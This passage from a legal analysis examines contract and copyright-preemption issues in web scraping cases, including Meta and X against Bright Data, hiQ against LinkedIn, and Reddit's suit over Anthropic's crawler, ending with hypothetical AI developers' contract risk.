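He accepted that Meta's reading was arguable. The ban on automated collection does not mention accounts, and Instagram's terms applied to people who "create an Instagram account or use Instagram", which suggests the two are different. He resolved the remaining doubt against Meta because it had written the terms and offered them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

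Bright Data had scraped while it had accounts, but Judge Chen called those accounts "entirely incidental" to the scraping. Similarly, if a gym's members agree not to take photographs and one of them photographs the building from the street, the membership has nothing to do with the photograph. Any member of the public who opens a Facebook page uses Meta's servers, so the comparison holds even though Meta would object that using its servers puts a scraper inside the building.

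Meta could have avoided this argument by proving that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. But the dataset its anti-scraping team examined was advertised as data from "public profiles". Meta showed that Bright Data had once supplied Instagram data that was not public at the time, but Judge Chen pointed out that the data might have been public earlier, before the user changed a privacy setting. Meta also showed that a Bright Data tool was compatible with Puppeteer, a program that can automate logging in, but not that Bright Data had used it to log in. Before ruling, Judge Chen had refused to let Meta file supplemental evidence.

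Bright Data's ability to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, did not help Meta either. Judge Chen thought a CAPTCHA slows bots down without making a page private, and that Meta had "left the gate open" by not requiring a password. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether a site could also close the gate by blocking a scraper's internet addresses or telling robots to stay out. The answer matters less for Reddit, because its agreement does not depend on a login. But under Judge Chen's reasoning, Reddit's allegation that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards would not show that ClaudeBot collected anything private.

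### Terms that outlive an account

Facebook's terms also had a survival clause, under which certain sections would "remain in place" after a user closed an account. One of those sections banned automated collection. Meta argued that a former account holder could therefore never scrape Facebook.

California courts avoid reading a contract as a perpetual promise unless its wording clearly requires that. Judge Chen thought the wording here was far from clear, since the surviving section also included rules on who may hold an account. Meta's reading would also have had an absurd result. Someone who opened an account and deleted it minutes later would be barred for life from scraping that people who had never joined could still do.

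The judge read the survival clause as preserving claims about earlier breaches. If Bright Data had scraped while logged in, for example, Meta could still have sued it for selling that data after the accounts closed. Instagram's terms had no survival clause. The judge also quoted a Ninth Circuit warning that letting companies decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies".

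Reddit's theory works without a survival clause because it treats every visit as a new acceptance. McCarthy asked whether a scraper without an account could also "terminate" the contract and keep scraping. Under Reddit's theory, a letter rejecting the agreement would stop having effect at the crawler's next visit. Judge Chen did not have to decide whether a visit after an express refusal could count as agreement. He read Meta's terms as attaching no conditions to logged-off visits, so Bright Data had nothing to accept or refuse.

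This also makes the decision easier to reconcile with Verio than McCarthy feared. Under the Verio rule, a visitor accepts only the conditions that the site has attached to what it offers. McCarthy called the Meta decision an "earthquake" because scrapers who knew of a site's ban had historically lost whether or not they were logged in. But he also wondered whether the result depended on Meta's wording, and it largely did.

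### The hiQ contract ruling

Fifteen months earlier, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Judge Chen had found that a scraper did breach a site's terms. hiQ sold employers predictions about which staff were likely to leave, based mainly on public LinkedIn profiles it had scraped. It also hired contractors, known as turkers, to log in and check identities by hand. When LinkedIn restricted the turkers' real accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones.

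LinkedIn's user agreement banned scraping and stated that anyone "accessing or using" its services was entering a binding contract. hiQ had accepted the agreement when it ran advertisements and signed up for LinkedIn subscriptions, and had known about the scraping ban since at least 2015. It did not dispute that a contract existed, but argued that the agreement was ambiguous because it warned members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Judge Chen replied that a warning to members does not give scrapers permission. He found that hiQ had breached the agreement through both its scraping and the fake accounts.

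He added that LinkedIn could win on the fake accounts without proving appreciable harm, because a court can award nominal damages, a token sum, for a breach of contract. That would help Reddit if the visits it counted turn out to have cost it almost nothing. LinkedIn's experts attributed more than 50 billion requests in 18 months to hiQ, 500,000 times Reddit's figure for Anthropic.

LinkedIn won summary judgment on its contract claim only for the fake accounts, not for the scraping. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (McCarthy, 2022) reports the judgment without that limit. A jury might still have excused the scraping by finding that LinkedIn had given up its right to object, or had led hiQ to believe that it would not. LinkedIn employees had suspected the scraping in 2014, then spent years attending hiQ's conferences and even receiving awards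 there. *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (Proskauer, 2022) reports that the companies agreed to settle in December 2022.

Anthropic could try a similar defence for its early scraping, since its 2021 paper listed the subreddits it had used and Reddit's chief executive did not complain publicly until 2024. The defence would be weaker, because failing to react to a research paper is much less significant than accepting an award from the scraper. It could also hardly cover visits after Reddit had objected.

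The dispute is better known for a ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In 2017 LinkedIn threatened hiQ with a claim under that law, and hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, holding that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the law applied to public profiles.

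That ruling concerned whether a scraper breaks into a computer by opening a public page. A contract claim concerns whether the scraper has broken a promise, which it can do without breaking into a computer. AI companies therefore cannot rely on the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ* decisions as a defence to Reddit's contract claim. Goldman noted in comments on McCarthy's 2022 post that hiQ had to win on every legal theory to keep scraping.

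### Reddit's wording beside Meta's

Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), available on the website of California's attorney general, includes a copy of Reddit's user agreement. That version took effect on 16 September 2024 and applies to "your access to and use of" Reddit's websites, apps and other services. Meta has since revised its own terms. According to ConductAtlas, a website that compares platforms' terms, they now ban automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in to Facebook.

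| Terms | Conduct they apply to | Ban on scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, in the Bright Data case | "your use of Facebook" and other Meta products | No collecting data by "automated means" without permission |
| Facebook, as revised | Same ban, "regardless of whether" the collector is logged in | No automated collection without permission |
| LinkedIn, in the hiQ case | "accessing or using our services" | No software or robots to "scrape", "crawl" or "spider" |
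| Reddit, from September 2024 | "access to and use of" its services | No scraping without "prior written consent" |

All four sets of terms ban scraping, but they differ in whom the ban covers. Reddit's wording is close to LinkedIn's and to the 2009 clause that Meta removed. Judge Chen called that clause a "clear provision" covering both logged-in and logged-off users. His reasoning suggests that Reddit's agreement covers a crawler without an account. Neither of his orders binds the San Francisco court, but both apply California contract law. Anthropic's counsel also told Judge Thompson that the agreement prohibits scraping, which would make it awkward to argue now that the ban applies only to account holders.

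The September 2024 version covers only some of the visits. For earlier visits, Reddit would need to show that the versions then in force were as broad.

Broad wording can extend what a contract covers, but it cannot make someone a party to the contract. Judge Chen applied this principle in the *Meta* order when he wrote that people who do not subscribe to Meta's services "do not see the Terms and cannot be bound thereby". Meta's revised clause would now cover an advertiser like Bright Data, but it cannot by itself bind a scraper that never agreed to the terms. Reddit is in a better position than Meta was, because Reddit's home page at least had a link to the agreement.

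Bright Data's contract with Meta did not cover its scraping, while hiQ's contract did. Reddit's agreement, unlike Meta's, probably covers the scraping, but Anthropic may never have agreed to it.

### Company accounts and employees' accounts

A crawler operator with no account on the site can use the *Meta* decision as a defence only against terms worded like Meta's old ones. An operator scraping Reddit has to argue instead that no contract exists, because Reddit's terms are worded differently.

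If Anthropic had opened a company account to advertise on Reddit or answer questions about Claude, Reddit could argue that Anthropic accepted the user agreement then and that ClaudeBot's later visits breached it. hiQ and Bright Data had both used their accounts for advertising, and both scraped public pages, but the agreement hiQ accepted covered every kind of access.

Anthropic would answer that such an account was as incidental to its crawling as Bright Data's was. That argument is weaker against Reddit, because Judge Chen tied it to the purpose of Meta's terms, which he thought was to stop account holders from abusing their access. The hiQ case does not settle the point either, because hiQ never argued that its agreement didn't cover logged-out scraping.

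One of the judge's concerns could still help Anthropic. If Reddit's link gives ordinary visitors too little notice to bind them, a company that had once opened an account would be barred from scraping pages that its competitors could scrape. That would resemble the result he called absurd in Meta's case, especially if the company had since closed the account.

An employee's account can bind Anthropic only if the employee acted on its behalf. In the *hiQ* order, for example, the court held hiQ responsible for the turkers' fake accounts because hiQ had instructed them how to log in, which made them its agents for that purpose.

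The order also concerns when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. California law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work if they have a duty to report it. hiQ wanted to show that LinkedIn had known about the scraping since 2014, when members of a team supporting its human resources group discussed their suspicions by email. LinkedIn replied that watching for scrapers was not those employees' job, and Judge Chen left the question for a jury. Under the same rule, an Anthropic engineer who read Reddit's terms while building the crawler would probably have had a duty to report them, but a colleague on another team who read them when opening a personal account probably would not.

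## X Corp. v. Bright Data: when copyright law overrides a ban on scraping

A court can refuse to enforce a contract even after finding that the parties made it and one of them broke it. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), Marvel had agreed to pay an inventor royalties on a Spider-Man toy, with no end date. The Supreme Court held that the inventor could not collect royalties after his patent expired, because federal patent law leaves an invention free for anyone to use once its patent expires. Contracts get their force from state law, and the US Constitution puts federal law above state law.

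Anthropic wants a similar result under copyright law. The decision that helps it most is *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a May 2024 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on the scraping of X. Judge William Alsup held that X's terms bound Bright Data, the data company that Meta had also sued, but that X could not enforce the terms' ban on scraping and selling posts.

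### Bright Data's contract with X

X's terms barred scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. They also barred copying, distributing or selling posts except through interfaces that X provided and charged developers to use. X alleged that Bright Data scraped posts anyway, sold them, and sold tools that let its customers do the same.

Bright Data had agreed to the terms by registering an X account, as early as February 2016. It argued that it had since ended the contract by closing the account. Judge Alsup thought this made no difference, because Bright Data had known the terms throughout and had accepted them again by continuing to scrape. He wrote that the Ninth Circuit's strict rules on notice should protect many of X's visitors, but not a company that knew the terms and was "a sophisticated party to boot".

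Reddit could use that part of the order. Judge Alsup treated scraping as acceptance of the terms under California law if the company knew them, even though X had not alleged that Bright Data used an account to scrape. Reddit would still have to prove that Anthropic knew its terms.

Judge Alsup then divided X's contract claim into two parts, access and copying. X claimed that Bright Data had used X's servers in ways the terms forbade, and that it had taken posts and sold them. The access part failed because X had not alleged any damage from the visits themselves. At the hearing, X's lawyer admitted that "we don't know exactly how much intrusion there has been". X could fix the access part by alleging more facts, but the copying part had a legal flaw.

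### A private copyright system

Like Reddit's users, people who post on X keep their copyrights and give the site only a non-exclusive licence, so X has no right to stop others from copying their posts. Similarly, if a café has permission to hang a photographer's pictures and a magazine reprints them, only the photographer can sue the magazine.

X's terms nevertheless forbade the copying. Judge Alsup concluded that X was using state law to give itself a power to exclude others that copyright law had left with X's users. X could have asked users for ownership or an exclusive licence, but that would have risked the protection federal law gives companies that merely carry other people's content, including a general immunity from suits over what users post. Alsup wrote that X "wants it both ways", meaning that it wanted to keep this protection and still exclude others from its users' content.

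He found that enforcing the ban would conflict with the Copyright Act in three ways:

- It would let X decide who may copy a photograph posted on its site, although that decision belongs to the photographer.
- It would remove fair use, because anyone who wanted to copy posts would need X's consent.
- It would restrict material that Congress left free for everyone, such as usernames, likes and short comments, which are not original enough for copyright.

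The first conflict seems the weakest. X's terms barred Bright Data from collecting pictures in bulk from the site where people had posted them, but a photographer could still send the same picture to Bright Data, as X later said explicitly. The third conflict is harder for X to answer, because nobody owns a copyright in a count of likes.

Judge Alsup left room for state law to protect an interest that copyright does not serve, such as users' privacy, even if doing so makes copying harder. But he wrote that X was not trying to protect its users' privacy and was willing to let others copy their posts "so long as it gets paid".

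### What X could repair

X hired new lawyers and proposed a revised complaint. In a second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order, dated 26 November 2024, Judge Alsup let the access part of the contract claim go ahead. X now alleged that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its traffic but concentrated on certain parts of the site, where they could account for 99% of requests. X said this overloaded particular servers and that it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity.

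The judge refused to let X revive the copying part of its case, although X had added a statement that it claimed no exclusive copyright in its users' posts. He said copyright law can preempt a contract claim "even or especially if" the plaintiff disclaims copyright, since the purpose of the analysis is to look past the label on the claim. He compared X to a historian who has gathered quotations and facts into a book. If a second historian takes only the quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but has no claim over the copying.

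Access and copying are hard to separate completely. In its claim for interference with contracts, X also sought the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's official data service. Bright Data objected that those were fees for scraping. Judge Alsup let X pursue them as damages for improper access, reasoning that customers without access could not have scraped anything. He warned that the theory might not hold up as the facts developed. If it does, a website that cannot enforce its ban on copying could still recover lost licence fees through its rules on access.

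Bright Data countersued, alleging that X's terms created an illegal monopoly over public data. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup let most of those claims proceed in April. *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that two months later the companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, and the case was put on hold. If they settled, the Ninth Circuit would not review Alsup's preemption ruling.

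### Conflict preemption and section 301

Judge Thompson's test comes from Section 301 of the Copyright Act, an express preemption clause in which Congress displaced state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Under conflict preemption, a court can find a state-law right displaced without such a clause if enforcing that right would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

The two tests can give different answers about the same terms. Under section 301, a court compares the contract right with copyright and may find them different because a contract claim requires a promise. Under conflict preemption, the court considers the effect of letting the website enforce that promise against everyone who visits. Judge Alsup distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms", which visitors cannot negotiate, from an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated companies. If X and Bright Data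 had negotiated a licence with a ban on reselling posts, his reasoning would probably not have affected that ban.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* calls this use of conflict preemption against a contract claim "groundbreaking". A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, argues that Judge Alsup finally asked the right question and that his approach was a smart way to avoid the many Ninth Circuit cases rejecting express preemption of contract claims.

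Avoiding those cases is also open to the objection that Congress chose in section 301 which rights to displace, and a judge who displaces more of them on policy grounds arguably rewrites that choice. Judge Alsup answered with *Ryan*, one of the cases that helped Reddit on remand. In *Ryan*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that claims survive if they fall outside section 301 "and are not otherwise in conflict with the Act". The Ninth Circuit has therefore recognised the second test, but Judge Alsup found no decision in which it had ruled on his question.

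The judge also thought X was free to block scrapers by technical means but not by contract, which may seem odd. A likely justification is that if X put every post behind a password, it would lose the readers who come because its pages are public. A contractual ban would let X keep those readers and still charge for copying.

Conflict preemption defeats a state claim but, unlike complete preemption, does not turn it into a federal one, so it cannot move the case to federal court. Reddit relied on *ARCO v. Montana*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000, which holds that such a conflict is a defence and "does not confer federal jurisdiction".

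But state judges must apply federal law too, so they can dismiss a claim on this ground. A federal judge can do the same if the case is properly in federal court, as X's was. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes a similar dispute, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio for breach of an open-source software licence. Vizio removed the case to federal court on copyright grounds and, like Anthropic, had to return to state court. Meeker thought Judge Alsup's focus on conflict preemption could be a basis for an appeal in the Vizio case.

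### When a promise not to copy is a copyright claim

Appeals courts also disagree about how section 301 applies to contracts.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced a licence that came with a telephone directory on CD-ROM. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought the cheap consumer edition, licensed only for non-commercial use, and sold online access to its listings. The court reasoned, as Reddit stressed on remand, that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties, so someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence.

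*ProCD* is hard to reconcile with Judge Alsup's third conflict, because ProCD used a contract to control facts that copyright leaves free. But the Seventh Circuit was more cautious than its result suggests. In a passage that Judge Alsup quoted, the court called it "prudent" not to adopt a rule that anything labeled "contract" escapes preemption.

The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the song lyrics case. Google had allegedly promised not to copy the lyrics, and the court saw no real difference between a claim for breaking that promise and a copyright claim. Under the reasoning in *ProCD*, the promise itself would have made the two claims different. Reddit's lawyers acknowledged that the Sixth Circuit also generally finds a contract claim preempted if the only promise is not to copy. McCarthy thought *ML Genius* and related cases gave Anthropic "very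 strong arguments" against Reddit's contract claim.

The Ninth Circuit is closer to *ProCD*. Besides *MDY* and *Ryan*, Reddit cited *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished a limit on how customers could use a program's output from a limit on copying it. But the judges in *MDY* and *Ryan* wrote only that contract claims "usually" or "generally" survive, which leaves open whether a claim survives when the contract only forbids copying.

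In *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), the California appeal court looked at what was promised, an approach closer to that of *ML Genius*. A promise to pay for content or to crawl a site slowly should then survive, but a bare promise not to copy should not. *Kabehie* carries more weight in the San Francisco court than *ProCD* or the Ninth Circuit cases. If the judge instead accepts Judge Alsup's conflict argument, this disagreement matters less, because a contract can then be different in kind from copyright and still be unenforceable.

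### Fair use and a promise not to copy

A ruling that training Claude on Reddit's posts was fair use would not automatically defeat the contract claim. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, fair use of a work does not infringe copyright, but the section does not excuse a broken promise. For example, a critic may quote a few lines of a novel without permission, but one who received an early copy in return for promising not to quote it before publication would still break that promise by quoting it. Reddit therefore dismissed fair use as a defence to "a hypothetical claim that Reddit never alleged".

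Fair use can still help Anthropic indirectly, through conflict preemption. Judge Alsup never decided whether Bright Data's copying was fair use. He wrote that fair use might or might not apply in a particular case, but that X's terms would eliminate it in every case. Anthropic can make the same argument about Reddit's user agreement without proving that its own training was fair use.

Reddit could answer that people can give up legal rights by contract, as the critic did. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), which Reddit also cited, the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that forbade customers to take the program apart to see how it worked, even if copyright law would have allowed it. Judge Alsup was concerned about scale. If one critic gives up the right to quote a novel, everyone else can still quote it, whereas X's terms would have applied to hundreds of millions of users.

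### Reddit's terms beside X's

Reddit's lawyers addressed the X decision in a single footnote of their remand motion, and only on the question of jurisdiction. They did not argue there that Judge Alsup was wrong, or that Reddit's terms differ from X's in ways that matter. They wrote that the weight of authority rules out preemption even as a defence in "almost identical situations", but the main cases they cited concern section 301.

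Anthropic relies on both kinds of preemption. Its 2026 demurrer, quoted in MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), calls the rights Reddit asserts "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act. "Equivalent" is the language of section 301, and "in conflict" refers to the argument that succeeded against X.

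Reddit is in much the same position as X on ownership. It told the court that it claims no copyright in the data, and a similar statement did not help X in November 2024.

Reddit puts more weight on its rules about access, such as those on robots.txt and overloading its servers. Its lawyers argued that the user agreement governs the overall use of the site, so its bans on scraping and commercial exploitation are "incidental". But X's terms also regulated access, by requiring visitors to use X's published interfaces, and Judge Alsup still found that copyright law overrode the ban on copying. If a state judge divides Reddit's claim in the same way, the rule on robots.txt should survive, but the ban on commercial exploitation may not. The scraping ban could survive or fail, because Reddit treats scraping as a way of using its site, whereas Judge Alsup quoted a Ninth Circuit definition in which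 scraping includes copying the data.

Judge Thompson's remand order fits this division better than its result suggests. In her conclusion, quoted by Bloomberg Law, she relied on limits on "the method and purpose of access", harm to servers, promises about privacy, and misrepresentation. Judge Alsup had left room for similar claims about how a scraper gains access, server damage, privacy and deception. The main difference is that she also relied on purpose, and a limit on what a visitor may do with a post after collecting it is close to a limit on copying.

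If only the access rules survive, Reddit's server costs will matter much more. Reddit alleges that Anthropic reduced the server capacity Reddit "can devote to its legitimate users", a passage McCarthy quotes. X's first complaint used almost the same words, and Judge Alsup called them conclusory. Reddit's content delivery bills are a more concrete cost, but the visits it counted added only a trivial amount to them. Reddit may therefore try, as X did, to claim lost licence fees as damages for improper access.

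Deleted posts give Reddit its best chance of distinguishing its case from X's. X argued in its revised complaint that it could not make sure scrapers deleted posts its users had removed. Judge Alsup replied that this was a reason to bring a privacy claim, which X had not done. Reddit has come closer to bringing one, because its interference claim is based on the privacy and deletion promises it made to its users. McCarthy thinks the interference claim is Reddit's strongest.

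The contract claim is less clearly about privacy. Reddit says the breach made it harder to protect its users, but it also wants the licence fees it lost. An order requiring Anthropic to remove deleted posts would protect the users who deleted them, but damages based on what Google pays would protect Reddit's licensing business. Judge Alsup held that X could not use its terms to protect the same kind of business.

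## Reddit v. Anthropic in state court since the remand

In June 2026, less than three months after Judge Thompson returned the case to San Francisco, Anthropic filed a demurrer asking the state court to reject Reddit's complaint. The latest known step on the demurrer is the hearing before Judge Harold Kahn on 12 August.

Judge Kahn may have ruled since the hearing. Under California's constitution, judges cannot be paid while any matter has been awaiting their decision for more than 90 days. If Kahn took the demurrer under submission at the end of the hearing, the 90 days ran out on 10 November, though they would have started later if he asked for more briefing. On 26 September Rijo said that Anthropic had still not had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits, which suggests that Kahn had not overruled the demurrer by then.

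### What Anthropic argued

Besides preemption, Anthropic argued that Reddit "fails to allege facts sufficient for a viable cause of action", according to a passage quoted by MLex. This is close to the wording of section 430.10 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which lists the permitted grounds for a demurrer. Defendants use the phrase whichever part of a claim they think is missing. It could cover an argument that Reddit never explained how or when Anthropic learned of the user agreement, but the phrase alone does not show that Anthropic made that argument.

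Anthropic had good reasons to concentrate on preemption, which is mostly a question of law and could end the whole case. An objection about notice could defeat only the contract claim, and Reddit could probably answer it by adding facts to the complaint.

Notice is also hard to contest on a demurrer. Reddit alleged that it "prominently displayed" the link to its terms, and Judge Kahn has to accept that allegation unless he treats "prominently" as a conclusion rather than a fact. Anthropic could not normally use a screenshot to rebut it. Goldman's account of scrolling down the home page to find the link would be useful later, when a judge can consider evidence.

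Section 430.10 also lets a defendant object if a complaint leaves unclear whether a contract is written, oral or implied by conduct. Reddit's theory combines two of these, because the terms are in writing but Reddit says Anthropic accepted them by visiting the site. The classification matters because a plaintiff in California has four years to sue on a written contract and two years on an unwritten one. Reddit sued in June 2025 over training that it dates back to December 2021. Under a two-year limit, it could lose its claim for anything before June 2023, unless it could not have discovered the scraping sooner. Courts usually treat written terms accepted by conduct as a written contract, so Reddit probably has four years.

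### The privacy argument

Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Reddit's lawyers told Judge Kahn Anthropic had scraped posts and had also violated Reddit's privacy policies and other obligations on how companies may use its users' data. The judge questioned the preemption argument intensively and appeared receptive to the privacy point, but did not indicate how he would rule.

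Reddit's privacy argument helps it against preemption but does much less to show that a contract exists. A privacy policy mainly contains a company's promises to its own users. Someone who steals a hospital's records may break several laws, but not the hospital's promise of confidentiality to its patients, because the thief never made that promise. Similarly, Anthropic could have breached Reddit's privacy rules as a matter of contract only if it had first agreed to follow them.

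Reddit's interference claim avoids this difficulty because it rests on Reddit's contracts with its users. But Reddit must prove that Anthropic knew those contracts existed, and the main one is the same user agreement. Evidence that someone at Anthropic had read the agreement would help with both claims. Judge Kahn could also let the interference claim continue based on the privacy argument, without deciding whether Anthropic accepted Reddit's terms.

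### What a ruling would mean for the "contractually bound" statement

If Judge Kahn overrules the demurrer, the contract claim proceeds and Anthropic must file an answer, usually within ten days. The answer would be Anthropic's first formal response to the allegation that it agreed to Reddit's terms. It may not be informative, because California lets a defendant deny everything in a single sentence if the plaintiff did not swear to the complaint.

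Such a ruling would lend some support to Judge Thompson's reading of the complaint, but only if Judge Kahn considered whether Reddit had properly alleged a contract. He might address only preemption. Either way, Anthropic could still deny at trial that it ever agreed to the contract.

A judge could also overrule the demurrer while agreeing with Anthropic about part of the contract claim. In the X case, Judge Alsup divided the contract claim into access and copying and let only the access part proceed. A California judge generally cannot do this on a demurrer, which must defeat a whole claim or fail. If Reddit's rule on robots.txt is enough to sustain the contract claim, the ban on commercial exploitation stays in the case too. Anthropic would need to file a motion to strike to remove it.

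The effect of sustaining the demurrer would depend on the reason. If Judge Kahn decided that copyright law preempts the contract claim, Reddit would lose that claim even if Anthropic had agreed to the entire user agreement. Judge Thompson's statement would then not help Reddit, and the ruling would not settle whether the statement was correct.

A decision that Reddit had not alleged enough about notice would come much closer to contradicting the federal judge, because a state judge would have concluded that the allegations on which she called the companies contractually bound do not describe a contract. But that decision might not be final, because California judges normally let a plaintiff amend if there is a reasonable possibility of fixing the problem. Reddit might fix it by stating when it warned Anthropic, whom it warned there and what it told them.

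If Judge Kahn sustained the demurrer to every claim without letting Reddit amend, Reddit could appeal from the resulting judgment. The Court of Appeal would then consider the complaint afresh, and if it published its opinion, trial judges throughout California would have to follow it. If Anthropic lost, it would have no right to appeal at that stage and could only ask the Court of Appeal to step in early, which California's appeal courts seldom do.

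### If the bot copied the user agreement

In its 17 July opposition to the demurrer, Reddit reportedly made the more specific claim that Anthropic's bot had copied the user agreement itself. That report is unconfirmed, but such copying would remove the largest difference between Reddit's case and *Verio*, which is that a crawler normally receives only a link to Reddit's terms. If the bot followed that link and saved the page, Anthropic had the full text, including the clause stating that using Reddit means accepting the agreement.

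Judge Kahn could not rely on this fact just because it appeared in a brief. On a demurrer, he considers only the complaint and a narrow class of facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. If the complaint does not include the allegation, at this stage it would mainly show that Reddit has something worth adding to it.

At trial, the date of the copy would matter, because a copy that the bot made in March 2025 could not show that Anthropic knew the terms when it collected posts in 2022. The text might also have come from somewhere other than Reddit. California's attorney general, for instance, has posted a report that includes the September 2024 version. So neither finding the agreement in Anthropic's training data nor getting Claude to recite it would prove that ClaudeBot had fetched it from Reddit.

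Even a dated copy from Reddit's own website would not show that a person had read it. To prove notice from the copy alone, Reddit would need Atkinson's argument that a company has notice of whatever terms its bot copies, which no California court is known to have adopted. Without that argument, the copy is still useful circumstantial evidence, because an engineer might have come across it while checking what the crawler had collected. Reddit's lawyers could ask whether that happened.

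Reddit would also have to show that Anthropic assented to the agreement, and copying a document is not agreeing to it. Reddit would have a stronger argument if Anthropic kept collecting posts after someone there had learned what the agreement said.

### The records that would settle it

In California, a pending demurrer does not automatically stop discovery, so Reddit can ask for Anthropic's records before Judge Kahn rules.

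Companies in this position often argue first about a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material. Anthropic would not want Reddit's business staff to read how its crawler chooses pages, and Reddit has similar reasons to guard its methods of detecting bots. If Anthropic withholds material, Reddit can file a motion to compel and must show good cause for the request. To prove a contract, Reddit has a better case for asking who at Anthropic knew of the user agreement than for demanding every Reddit post in the training data. The posts would show what Anthropic took, which bears more on breach and damages.

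Server logs are the obvious starting point. A typical entry records the time of a request, the IP address it came from, the name the bot gave, the page it asked for and a status code. A code of 200 means the server sent the page, while 403 means it refused. Reddit could use these codes to tell which of its 100,000 visits succeeded and which were only attempts. Any requests for the user agreement would show when a copy was made. Comparing the logs with Anthropic's crawl records would show whether an impostor had sent some of the requests.

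Logs for the earlier years may no longer exist, since many companies delete them after a few weeks or months. Anthropic's records of what it collected and when could be the only good evidence for the period before 2024.

Requests for robots.txt would appear in the same logs. On their own, they would be evidence only that Anthropic knew Reddit objected, but they could show more if the file contained a comment about the terms. Crawlers ignore comments, but a person reading the file can see them. Reddit would then have to produce the version of the file in use on the day and show that somebody at Anthropic had looked at it.

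Account records are more promising. Reddit could look for accounts registered with Anthropic email addresses, any advertising Anthropic bought, and applications to use Reddit's official data interface. Each would have a date, and Reddit may be able to reconstruct the screen the person saw. An application to the data interface would be particularly useful if it came from one of the researchers who worked on the 2021 paper, because that person would have been acting for Anthropic. The application might also have involved separate terms, and Reddit would then need to explain how those led to the user agreement.

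Reddit can find any warning it sent without Anthropic's cooperation, and a warning that quoted the acceptance clause would support the contract claim more than the rest of this evidence. The companies' licensing talks may also provide evidence, since Reddit had good reason to explain there why it thought Anthropic needed permission. Statements from the August 2025 mediation will not help, because California law generally keeps such statements out of court.

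Anthropic's most revealing record could be a note, if one exists, explaining why somebody added Reddit to the crawler's block list in mid-May 2024. Engineers often write a line or two about such a change. If the note mentions Reddit's terms, Reddit has evidence that Anthropic had actual notice of them more than a year before the suit. A note reading "Respect robots.txt" would help Reddit much less. The list's history would also show whether later visits got through because of a fault or because somebody removed the block on purpose.

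Anthropic's lawyers may have been the ones who read the user agreement, and Reddit could not obtain their advice about it because that advice would be privileged. The privilege covers what lawyers and clients tell each other, not the underlying facts, so Reddit can still ask Anthropic to admit or deny in writing that it had a copy of the agreement before a given date.

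## What AI crawlers risk when they ignore site terms

Another AI developer could be in a much better or worse position than Anthropic, depending on how it got the pages and what it knew. Suppose a California company runs a large gardening forum. Anyone can read it, but people who want to post must open an account and tick a box accepting the terms. The terms, which apply to anyone who accesses the site, ban scraping without written consent, commercial use of the posts, and traffic heavy enough to slow the servers. For visitors without an account, the only notice of the terms is a link at the bottom of each page.

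Five AI developers take posts from the forum or send software to it, and the forum sues each of them in California for breach of contract.

| What the developer does | Notice | Assent | Do the terms cover it? | Preemption risk | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawls while logged in | At sign-up | Ticked the box | Yes | High for the ban on commercial use, low for the traffic rule | Strong |
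| Crawls logged off after a written demand to stop | From the letter | Kept visiting | Yes | Same | Fairly strong, for later visits |
| Crawls logged off with no warning | Footer link only | Probably none | Yes, if there is a contract | Same | Weak |
| Buys or downloads a scraped dataset | Perhaps none | None | Only the ban on commercial use | High | Very weak |
| Supplies an AI agent to a user with an account | User had it at sign-up | User ticked the box | Yes, if the agent scrapes | Low unless the agent copies posts | Good against the user, weak against the developer |

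### Five developers, one set of terms

The first developer's engineer opened an account for the company, ticked the box and gave the crawler the password. The forum can prove notice and assent from its own records. Even terms as narrow as Meta's would cover a crawler that logs in. The developer's best defence is preemption, because a ban on commercial use resembles copyright whether or not the crawler logs in. But that defence would probably leave the traffic rule in force, and perhaps the scraping ban too.

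The second developer has no account. In March the forum's lawyers sent it a letter quoting the terms and telling it to stop, but it kept crawling the site. The *Verio* decision supports the forum's claim over visits after the letter, as does Judge Alsup's view that Bright Data accepted X's terms by scraping the site when it knew them. The claim would be less certain if the developer had written back to reject the terms, as Bright Data did with Meta.

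In October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that the company's undisclosed use of AI agents in Amazon's store violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, and that Amazon had asked Perplexity several times to stop. A letter like that is good evidence that the recipient knew about a ban, but the forum's letter should also quote the forum's acceptance clause.

The third developer crawls the same pages in the same way but has received no warning. Under *Nguyen* and *Long*, a footer link is not enough notice, so the forum probably has no contract to enforce. The lack of a warning letter is the main reason its claim is weak rather than fairly strong. The forum could still try Atkinson's argument that a company has notice of any terms its bot copies, if the forum's logs show that the crawler fetched the terms page.

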